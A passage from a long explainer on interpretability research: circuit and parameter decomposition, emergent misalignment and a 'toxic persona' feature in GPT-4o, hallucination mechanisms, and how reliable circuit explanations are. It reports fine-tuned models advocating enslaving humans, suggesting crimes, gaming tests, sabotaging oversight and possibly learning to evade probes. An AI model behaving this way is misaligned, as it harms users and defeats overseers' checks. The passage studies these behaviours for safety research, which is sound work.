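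### Ten thousand parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the 2026 version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and each token depended on 205 of them on average. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders instead used nearly all the features available to them, splitting broad features into narrower ones.

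The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the subcomponents but not Δ, the loss was 2.72. With only the subcomponents of nonzero importance, it was 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. That is a substantial drop in ability for a small model. The method needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained with the same objective.

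The subcomponents are especially useful for studying attention, because a single one can span several heads. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make several second-layer heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention. Another pair links forms of "to be" to an earlier "it", as in "it is likely", though the pair often picks out an unrelated "it" from a previous sentence. Studying one head at a time would reveal only part of either behaviour.

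The model also closes brackets, giving ">" a probability of 0.547 after "<u, v". Attention in the second layer carries information about the opening bracket to "v". This helps trigger a query in the third layer that finds an opening bracket and retrieves more detail about its type. As in the sparse model's quotation-mark circuit, a head finds the opening mark and copies what kind it is. The graph here contains 158 subcomponents, compared with 12 units in the sparse circuit, but the sizes aren't directly comparable because the models and units differ and the sparse circuit only has to choose between two closings.

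A smaller graph looks just as convincing. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for subcomponents that were enough to predict ">", without testing other combinations, they found 14. The same happened with "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her":

| Graph for "her" | Subcomponents | Probability with only these | Probability under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
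| Found without them | 6 | 0.895 | under 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two sensible paths, one carrying the princess's gender and the other detecting "lost", which often comes before a pronoun. They give "her" a higher probability than the full model's 0.586 because they leave out the parts that favour other words. They are enough to produce the answer, but they don't explain why the full model ranks it above the alternatives. The six subcomponents from the matching "prince" graph predict "his" when run on the princess sentence, which suggests that the male pronoun is the model's default.

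In the bracket graph, a simpler test is badly misleading. Removing the output subcomponents of the second attention layer at "v" from the full model reduces the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. The simpler test removes them from the 158-part graph with every unimportant part switched off, and the probability stays near 1. Under adversarial masks, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

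The decomposition isn't fully robust either. The adversary improves its masks in steps, and the more steps it gets, the more damage it does:

| Steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

An adversary that searches long enough can find combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents that wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits that hardly matter in practice. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

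They also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons and changed what it writes, so that the model completed emoticons with "o", a surprised face. A conventional method, training a small addition to the weights on 947 examples, got the same result with fewer side effects. When trained on only ten examples, the addition caused fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers had picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, so this is weak evidence about editing in general.

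### Which network the explanation is about

Gao and colleagues list every connection in a circuit, but in a network they built to be easy to explain. Their explanation applies to ordinary models only as far as training produces similar mechanisms in both kinds of network. There is some evidence that it does. Sparse and ordinary models both fail on long lists, and they find the same tokens hard to predict about as consistently as two ordinary models trained from different random starting points. But models can find the same tokens hard for different reasons, just as the clock and pizza networks reached the same answers by different algorithms.

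Bushnaq and colleagues study the original network. Every combination of their subcomponents is a possible setting of its weights, whereas transcoders substitute a wider network of a different design. This advantage is real but smaller than it sounds, because a matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The invented components for each training example also add up exactly to the original. The case for these subcomponents therefore rests on the ablation tests, which they only partly pass. The graphs also show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

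The adversarial tests also suggest that the sparse circuits could be missing parts. Gao and colleagues tested each circuit by replacing every unit outside it with that unit's average, all at once, and this kind of test made six subcomponents look sufficient for "her". They acknowledge that a stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other inputs, and that their circuits don't fully meet that standard. Their necessity tests and predicted failures do make it unlikely that the circuits are spurious.

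Each method could help check the other. Gao and colleagues have released their sparse models and circuits, so researchers could run parameter decomposition on a model in which all nine connections of the quotation-mark circuit are already known. If the decomposition recovered those connections without using information about the task, researchers would have more reason to trust it on the bracket circuit, where they have no known circuit to compare it with.

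## From a misaligned persona feature to its causes: what the method offers safety

Safety researchers want to explain model behaviour that could do great harm, and they usually start with the behaviour and work back towards the weights. Jan Betley and colleagues found a clear case of such behaviour in 2025, when they *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some advocated enslaving humans. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

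*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on 6,000 examples of bad advice on health, law, personal finance or car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training showed much the same effect, so the change can't come only from fine-tuning undoing the safety training.

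The bad tips about brakes don't mention robbery, so Wang and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had changed some quantity inside the model that was connected with both.

### Comparing a model with itself

They looked for it with *model diffing*, which compares a model's features before and after training. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that exists before chat training. Then they took four steps:

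1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 prompts, and calculate how much each feature's average activation changed.
2. Rank the features by their increase and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these features, and keep the ones that make the original model misbehave when added and make the fine-tuned models behave better when subtracted.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

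To steer, they changed the residual stream *h* at every token to

h′ = h + α × d

where *d* is the feature's direction in the dictionary and α is the strength. Enough steering will disrupt any model, so Wang and colleagues adjusted α for each feature to keep incoherent answers at 10% or less.

Ten features remained. The one with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase. It is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain. In chat data, it responds to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, and especially to those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the other nine concern sarcasm or fiction.

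Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment to varying degrees. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, reports that the suppression was almost complete in the insecure-code model but not in the model trained on bad legal information. It also calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument" because answers sometimes became incoherent or stopped abruptly.

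The toxic persona feature affects some kinds of bad behaviour but not others. Steering with it led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did lead to factual errors. The mixture of active features also depended on the training data. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activation of a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd or satirical answers. Those trained on subtly wrong advice instead showed more activation of a feature for understatement. Wang and colleagues treat these links as suggestive, and the comparison for satirical answers used only one training run per dataset.

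### Undoing the change

Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code removed the misalignment within about 120 examples, or one for every 50 that had caused it, except for one ambiguous answer that still counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving a misalignment score of 0.5% after 140 examples.

Despite these scores, the repair was incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice had stopped misbehaving in general, but it was more likely than the one retrained on secure code to write insecure code, the narrow habit that had led to the wider misbehaviour.

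OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features that had become *less* active. The largest decrease was in a feature that responds to clear, instructional writing. It is the most active feature at the marker that opens each assistant reply, and is slightly active on "you" in a user's message. Restoring this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

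Many features that could repair a misaligned model in this way did not make the original GPT-4o very misaligned when subtracted from it. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it. The original ranking missed the protective features because it listed only increases, and an explanation based on the toxic persona alone would have missed them too.

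### Four open models

GPT-4o's weights aren't public, so outside researchers have had to look for the same pattern in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. This comparison cancels out changes that come merely from training on text from that field.

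They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and a language model graded all 240 answers per model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning, across the three fields, and after steering a well-behaved model with its single most effective feature.

| Model | Misaligned after fine-tuning | Most effective feature | Misaligned after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
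| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21–27% | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

Gemma 3's feature closely resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona. The other three do not, although most of the effective features relate to power and control. Several of the Llama and Qwen features match ones that Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen found in those models in 2025 with a somewhat different method. The general finding has therefore held up in other models, but the evidence does not support a single evil persona common to all of them.

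Vetter and colleagues used their judgment to pick about 30 features per model from the features' descriptions, and only a fifth of those caused misalignment. As a control, they steered three of the models with features drawn at random from the 200 that had increased most. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, with an average best rate of 0.2% or less, compared with 2 to 5% for the chosen features. How much a feature had increased did not predict how well it steered, so a list of the largest changes provides only candidates, most of which do not cause misalignment.

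Steering could also reduce misalignment. In Gemma 2, subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations brought misalignment close to 1% in all three fields. Adding back a suppressed feature for claims about the assistant's role lowered the rate in the medical version of Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%. But steering with the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not remove it across fields. Like one input to an OR gate, a feature can be enough to produce misaligned answers when an experimenter adds it, even if the fine-tuned model produces them through a different mechanism.

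### What makes the persona feature active

Steering and sparse autoencoders don't show how a network produces a feature, and nobody has yet published which attention heads, neurons or earlier features activate GPT-4o's toxic persona feature. Explanations of the curve detectors and the quotation-mark circuit do include this step. Wang and colleagues suggest that further progress may require working at the level of circuits.

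They do propose an explanation for why training would strengthen the feature. A model could learn to predict 6,000 pieces of bad advice by learning each kind of error separately, but strengthening one existing feature that makes all of them more likely takes a much smaller change. If the model learned that feature from characters who also lie, threaten and steal, strengthening it makes those behaviours more likely too.

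Several results fit this account:

- Reasoning models trained to give incorrect answers sometimes mentioned another persona in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". The original model tended to mention its role as ChatGPT.
- Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment, although it gives the model only a score for each answer and no examples to imitate. So little information would hardly be enough to build a villain from nothing.
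- Edward Turner and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues describe, could cause the effect by adding a rank-one matrix, which writes only one direction, to a single weight matrix.

Turner's result is also the best lead for tracing the mechanism. If one added direction is enough, a researcher could look for the later weights that connect it to the persona feature, and would have far fewer candidates to check than in a fully retrained model.

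The claim that the persona existed before fine-tuning needs more care, because Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary on the base model, so it could not have revealed a new feature created by fine-tuning. Steering the *original* GPT-4o partly addresses this problem, because it shows that the persona direction could already produce malicious answers before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then comparing interventions on them with interventions on random sets of the same size.

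Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the original model already contains much of what determines where the misbehaviour will spread. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule, looking for a run that learned one of the narrow tasks just as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, but did not find a convincing one.

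*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct and stable rather than moving the assistant towards a harmful one. To separate the two, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in other personas as the base model did. If the assistant still turned malicious, the shift towards a harmful persona could happen without a collapse. Both processes may also occur together.

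### What built it

Explaining where the persona came from requires knowing which training data produced it. A feature's most active examples show what it responds to now, but the model may have learned it from a different kind of text. Vetter and colleagues tried to test whether the two kinds of text match. Because the models' own training data isn't public, they took a million web documents from an open training collection and ranked them by the average activation of each of 23 features that cause misalignment.

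The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, often from fan sites, and accounts of coercion and abuse. Features connected with sarcasm activated on mocking texts on many subjects. Much of this material was opinion writing, and it was not always harmful in itself.

Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 documents that most activated a feature raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases. But when Vetter and colleagues turned human-written documents for three selected features into question-and-answer pairs, training on those pairs did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

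The result changed when a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents:

| Training data for Gemma 3 | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text, lightly reformatted | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New pairs written by a language model, from the same documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New pairs written by a language model, from random documents | 4.0% | Under 10% |

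Villainous documents produced better seeds than random ones, so the subject matter makes a difference, but it isn't enough alone. Either the form of a direct answer to a user or something in the phrasing of model-written text also matters, and the experiment can't separate the two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, in which case clean question-and-answer pairs would do this more efficiently than a page from a fan site.

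Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained models on human-written errors, such as vulnerable code from public repositories and wrong answers to mathematics questions. After they excluded models that had become too incoherent, safety-trained GPT-4o showed less than 1% misalignment on every such dataset, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. This is mildly reassuring for developers who train on imperfect human data, but it isn't conclusive, because none of these datasets was as consistently malicious as the synthetic ones.

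None of the experiments shows that villain stories *created* the persona feature. To test that, someone would have to remove such stories from the pre-training data, train the model again and check whether the feature still formed. Vetter and colleagues did not have the computing budget to do this.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

Researchers have found more of the steps that lead to a feature in the case of another safety problem, invented facts. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for a known person or thing inhibit them. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name switches off the "can't answer" features and other features supply "basketball". If the name is an invented one, "Michael Batkin", nothing inhibits the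 "can't answer" features, and Haiku declines to guess.

The trouble is that recognising a name and knowing the requested fact are different things. In a simplified version with invented numbers, let the strength of "can't answer" be

max(0, 2 − 2.5 × familiarity of the name)

| Question | Familiarity | "Can't answer" | Does the model know the fact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous player's sport | 1.0 | 0 | Yes | Correct answer |
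| An invented person's sport | 0 | 2.0 | No | Declines |
| The title of a paper by a fairly well-known researcher | 0.8 | 0 | No | Invented title |

The third row is the error case. The formula includes whether the model recognizes the name but not whether it knows the fact, so names it recognizes but knows little about are risky. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and it named a well-known one that he did not write. They also caused the error deliberately by activating the known-entity features while asking about Batkin.

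Unlike the persona account so far, this explanation identifies earlier features, gives the sign of their effect on the later one, and predicts which questions the model should get wrong. But it is based on a small number of traced prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues offer it as one common cause of invented facts, not the only one.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small outside test, illustrates the gap between familiarity and knowledge. When asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower, the model confidently predicted Dubai, and steering the entity-recognition features affected this wrong answer too. The usable range of steering strengths was narrow and uneven. For Michael Jordan in Arabic, steering worked at the basic strength, broke down at twice that, and produced stray German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words at three times the basic strength or more.

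*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* shows that adjusting such features can make a model more willing to invent facts. Steering a single feature did not improve the model's choice of when to decline to answer. Removing 200 features, 0.3% of the dictionary, had a far larger effect than removing random ones, which would normally count as a success. A researcher who measured only how often the model declined would have reported an improvement, but on questions about known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to none.

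### Features as a training signal

If a model's activations carry information about whether it is making something up, a developer could use them during training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning. Open-ended writing usually has no simple test of correctness, and asking another language model to judge every answer is slow and often poorly calibrated. Goodfire instead computes the reward from probes that read features from the model's activations. The paper mainly uses this method to teach a model to make fewer unsupported claims and to correct the ones it makes.

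Many safety researchers are uneasy about basing a model's training reward on a probe. A probe is useful as a monitor because training has not rewarded the model for evading it. Once the reward depends on the probe, the model can score well either by no longer inventing facts or by changing its activations so that the probe doesn't detect the inventions. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, does not favor the honest solution. In the worst case, the model would hallucinate as before and the probe would no longer detect it.

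The developer could instead take the readings from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. Changes to the new model's activations then can't raise the reward unless they also change what it writes. This removes the most direct way to spoil the signal, but the new model could still learn to write false statements that probes on the frozen copy classify as well founded. Independent fact-checking would catch those. The developer could also keep a second set of probes out of training and compare its readings with those of the first.

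I think the worry is strongest for features like the toxic persona, whose whole value is as an early warning. A reader can look up an invented date afterwards, but has no comparable source for checking a model's intentions.

### What features add to behavioural tests

The best evidence that features can reveal a problem early comes from mixtures of good and bad data. Wang and colleagues replaced a growing share of a clean dataset with insecure code or bad health advice. The misalignment score stayed at zero until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code, but the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5%.

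It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues had trained on examples of cheating in programming tasks, for instance by changing the tests that check the code. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but other evaluations showed that it had become more deceptive. It more often claimed results from tools it did not have and more often sabotaged oversight. The feature therefore indicated a real problem that the main evaluation did not detect, although the other evaluations did.

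But Wang and colleagues chose the feature because it separated models they already knew to be misaligned, and an auditor facing an unknown problem would not have that knowledge. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that increased most. An auditor could have read through a list of that length, but would still have needed some idea of what bad behaviour to test for to learn which features mattered.

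Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They knew the misbehaviour in advance, it was common and easy to grade, and only a short period of training separated the two models. A 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues was closer to a real audit, because teams had to find a problem in a model without being told what it was. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problem and trace it to the training data.

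Simpler tools sometimes work just as well. Anna Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models behave better. This method needed no dictionary of two million features. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* likewise found that its sparse autoencoder feature classified no better than a linear probe, which scored 0.887, or a difference of averages, which scored 0.859. It concluded that the feature's advantage was that it could be interpreted.

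That advantage matters most when nobody yet knows what to look for. Researchers must collect misaligned answers before they can average them, but a dictionary's features can suggest that sarcasm or villains are involved before anyone has collected examples. Wang and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders led them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler methods did. The case for sparse autoencoders is weak once the behaviour is known and the aim is only to detect it. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being tested.

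## What the cases have in common, and how far the mechanisms can be trusted

Researchers can turn the toxic persona feature up or down, but they can't yet explain what activates it. They can explain in detail what activates curve detectors, but they have much less evidence about the detectors' effects. The table compares all nine cases, using one main feature from each. The last three columns show whether the explanation also holds for other inputs, related features in the same network, and other networks.

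| Feature | Method | Strongest test | Other inputs | Related features | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at one orientation | Reading weights | Neurons built from the description respond much like the natural ones | Yes | Yes, rotated copies | The feature recurs widely |
| V shape in cats and cars | Inspecting what activates the neuron | The label fits new shapes (not an intervention) | Partly | Claimed for over 100 pose neurons | Not tested |
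| "Preceded by this token" (induction) | Reading weights, scoring heads on repeated text | Removing induction heads ends nearly all in-context learning in small attention-only models | Yes, even random tokens | Similar heads copy words and roles | Yes, 34 transformers |
| Which name to avoid | Path patching | Adjusting four heads to act as they do with names nearly doubles accuracy on a colour task | Yes, within one sentence pattern | Partly | Yes, several small models |
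| State containing Dallas | Attribution graph | Swapping in "California" produces "Sacramento" | Partly, since each graph covers one prompt | Yes, other states | Similar swaps work in later Claude models |
| Sum modulo 113 | Fourier analysis | Deleting any of five waves raises the loss, and deleting others doesn't | Yes, all pairs | Yes, every frequency used | Partly, since some use other algorithms |
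| Characters so far in a line | Features, then geometry | Changing six dimensions decides whether the line breaks | Yes, widths of 15 to 150 | Yes, ten features on one curve | A similar curve in Llama |
| Type of quotation mark | Training with few nonzero weights | Deleting only the circuit ruins the task | Yes, within the task | No | The feature, but not the circuit |
| Toxic persona | Comparing features before and after fine-tuning | Adding it causes malicious answers | Yes, several kinds of bad advice | No shared mechanism known | A close match in one of four open models |

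### Patterns that recur

The most common pattern is lookup by address. Induction heads, the lookbacks that track beliefs and the quotation-mark circuit all find a stored label and copy the information that goes with it. Attention already works by comparing a query with keys, so transformers can learn this kind of lookup easily. The pattern may reflect the architecture more than anything about names or quotation marks.

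Features share a template where they represent a quantity that varies smoothly or repeats in a cycle. One description covers every curve orientation, and another covers every frequency in modular addition. Networks can also compare such quantities by rotating one against the other, as Haiku's boundary heads do with line lengths and the clock algorithm does with sums. Nobody has found a comparable template for personas, so researchers must explain those features one by one.

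Networks also tend to combine several partial answers into one. Haiku needs both paths to add 36 and 59, and no single frequency clearly separates the right sum from its neighbours. Some parallel paths are substitutes instead, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

Other mechanisms work by switching something off. Known names inhibit Haiku's "can't answer" features, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", and opposed curve detectors cancel each other's response to straight lines. A method that lists only active features, or only features whose activation has increased, will miss causes like these. Attribution graphs have this weakness, and so did OpenAI's first ranking of persona features.

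Researchers chose most of these cases because they could draw the input, count it or score the answer automatically, so the patterns may be more common in such convenient tasks than elsewhere. The explanations also differ greatly in completeness. The one for the mod-113 network is nearly complete, but the one for the names circuit leaves out what the MLP layers do.

### Neurons and circuits in different networks

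The simplest test of universality is to train the same network several times and look for matching neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), using five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They compared the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently had a counterpart that responded to the same inputs. Those neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. Some switched off attention heads, and others raised or lowered the certainty of the next-token prediction.

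The low figure may understate how much the networks have in common. Two networks could store the same feature along directions that mix their neurons differently, and a comparison of single neurons would miss it. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appeared early in training and that over 80% of them remained universal at later stages. Ablating them raised the loss significantly, so the networks depend on this small shared set.

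Networks could also share an algorithm but carry out its steps in different parts. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for this in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. For each saved copy of a model, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of its performance on each of four simple tasks, including the names task.

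Individual heads do not reliably keep the same role during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's performance held steady, apparently because other heads took over that role.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had also changed by measuring how much of each step ran through the expected heads. For example, if ablating every earlier head's route into the name movers lowers the score difference by 4, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads' route lowers it by 3, the S-inhibition heads account for 75% of that step. The measured shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. They stayed stable through training and were also high in the larger models.

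Some details varied between models. The model with 160 million parameters did not use duplicate-token heads, but the larger ones did. The heads that lower the scores of repeated names helped the Pythia models answer correctly, unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. All the Pythia models shared one architecture and one training set, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Trott's study of previous-token heads also used Pythia models, so it doesn't remove this limitation.

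At a coarser level, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how four small models developed during training and reported "an astonishing degree of universality" in their overall layout, but it examined only one of them closely.

### The dispute over convergent representations

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even between text models and image models. Under their *Platonic representation hypothesis*, all the models are approaching one description of the same world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

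Much of the dispute is about measurement. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares how similar every pair of inputs is in two models, while neighbour overlap compares only which inputs are closest to each other. If one model puts "cat" at a distance of 1 from "dog" and 5 from "car", and another uses distances of 1 and 50, "dog" is the nearest neighbour of "cat" in both, but the distances differ.

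Larger models can also score higher by chance, because they have more layers and researchers often report the best match between any two. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible layer pairings, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by measuring how far the real scores exceeded those from shuffled data. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), CKA and similar global measures then largely stopped rising with model size, but neighbour overlap kept rising.

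Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the correction itself can remove the trend when applied to a maximum over layers. They regard global convergence as an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. Among the models it compared, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models had a CKA similarity score of 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, so a high score can come from shared architecture. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the layers that determine the answer.

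Even clear evidence that networks converge on similar representations would not establish that they share mechanisms. Clock and pizza networks both represent numbers on circles, but they add them differently. The work on Pythia circuits is more relevant to mechanisms, although it covers far fewer models.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

The evidence from a single network may also fit more than one mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

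A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two procedures always give the same output but need different internal states. For example, when both inputs are true, the intermediate values in the first procedure ("A or B" and "A and B") are both true, while those in the second ("A without B" and "B without A") are both false.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that gave the right answers when run alone. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 mappings onto neurons.

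Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope that networks trained on more tasks have fewer competing explanations.

The circuit count is less alarming than it looks, because Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside a circuit before testing it. A circuit therefore passed if it could do the task by itself, whether or not the full network relied on it. The six-part graph that Bushnaq and colleagues found for "her" also looked sufficient until they tested it with adversarial masks. The algorithm search is harder to dismiss because it used interventions.

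*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists beyond toy networks, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers an explanation. If an answer depends on a sum of many contributions, different sets can reach the same total. Suppose five connections contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the answer needs 7. The connections worth 5 and 2 are enough, and so are those worth 4 and 3, although these two circuits share no connections. The argument depends on contributions adding up, at least for small changes.

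*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. If this holds more widely, researchers should be most suspicious of circuits for answers the model nearly got wrong.

Sometimes there are several circuits because the model actually uses several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different versions of one task could share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. It therefore groups examples by how the model seems to process them before looking for a circuit in each group.

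The analyst's choices add more variation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a careful researcher could defend either way, and concluded that circuit-level evidence is not robust to them. It focuses on explanations that a company might file with a regulator. *Certified Circuits* (2026) partly addresses the problem by guaranteeing that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the examples used to find it, but a stable method could still return the same wrong circuit every time.

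Researchers can also limit what they claim. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one example proves that a circuit of a given size can work, but proving that no smaller circuit works requires ruling out all of them. For a five-part circuit chosen from 20 components, that means ruling out 6,195 smaller sets. The number of trials needed to test a circuit also grows with the inverse square of its distance from the pass mark, so a circuit half as far from it needs four times as many.

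Another reply is that uniqueness may not matter. Méloux and colleagues describe an argument over interventions that might activate pathways the network normally leaves dormant. Defenders of the method answered that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the output. That is a good answer for someone who only wants control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the network will do on untested inputs, where two mechanisms that have agreed so far may predict different outputs.

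### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders raise a related doubt. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were those where the feature was active.

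In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred. A random network still carries information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday". The description of that feature will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

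The features did differ in later layers, where those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens and those in random networks remained tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with random networks. Their findings undermine description scores as evidence of learned computation, but not the evidence for "Texas" or the character count, because researchers changed those features and got predictable changes in a trained model's answers.

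The random seed also affects the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. When each dictionary had 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

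*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer. The features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Most of the others respond to rare surface forms and have little effect individually, but they reflect small groups of dimensions that do recur. For example, two autoencoders might describe the same plane using different pairs of perpendicular directions. If the pairs are 45 degrees apart, no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a direction in the other, although either pair describes the plane perfectly, so researchers would do better to compare the planes.

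### Replacements that work differently

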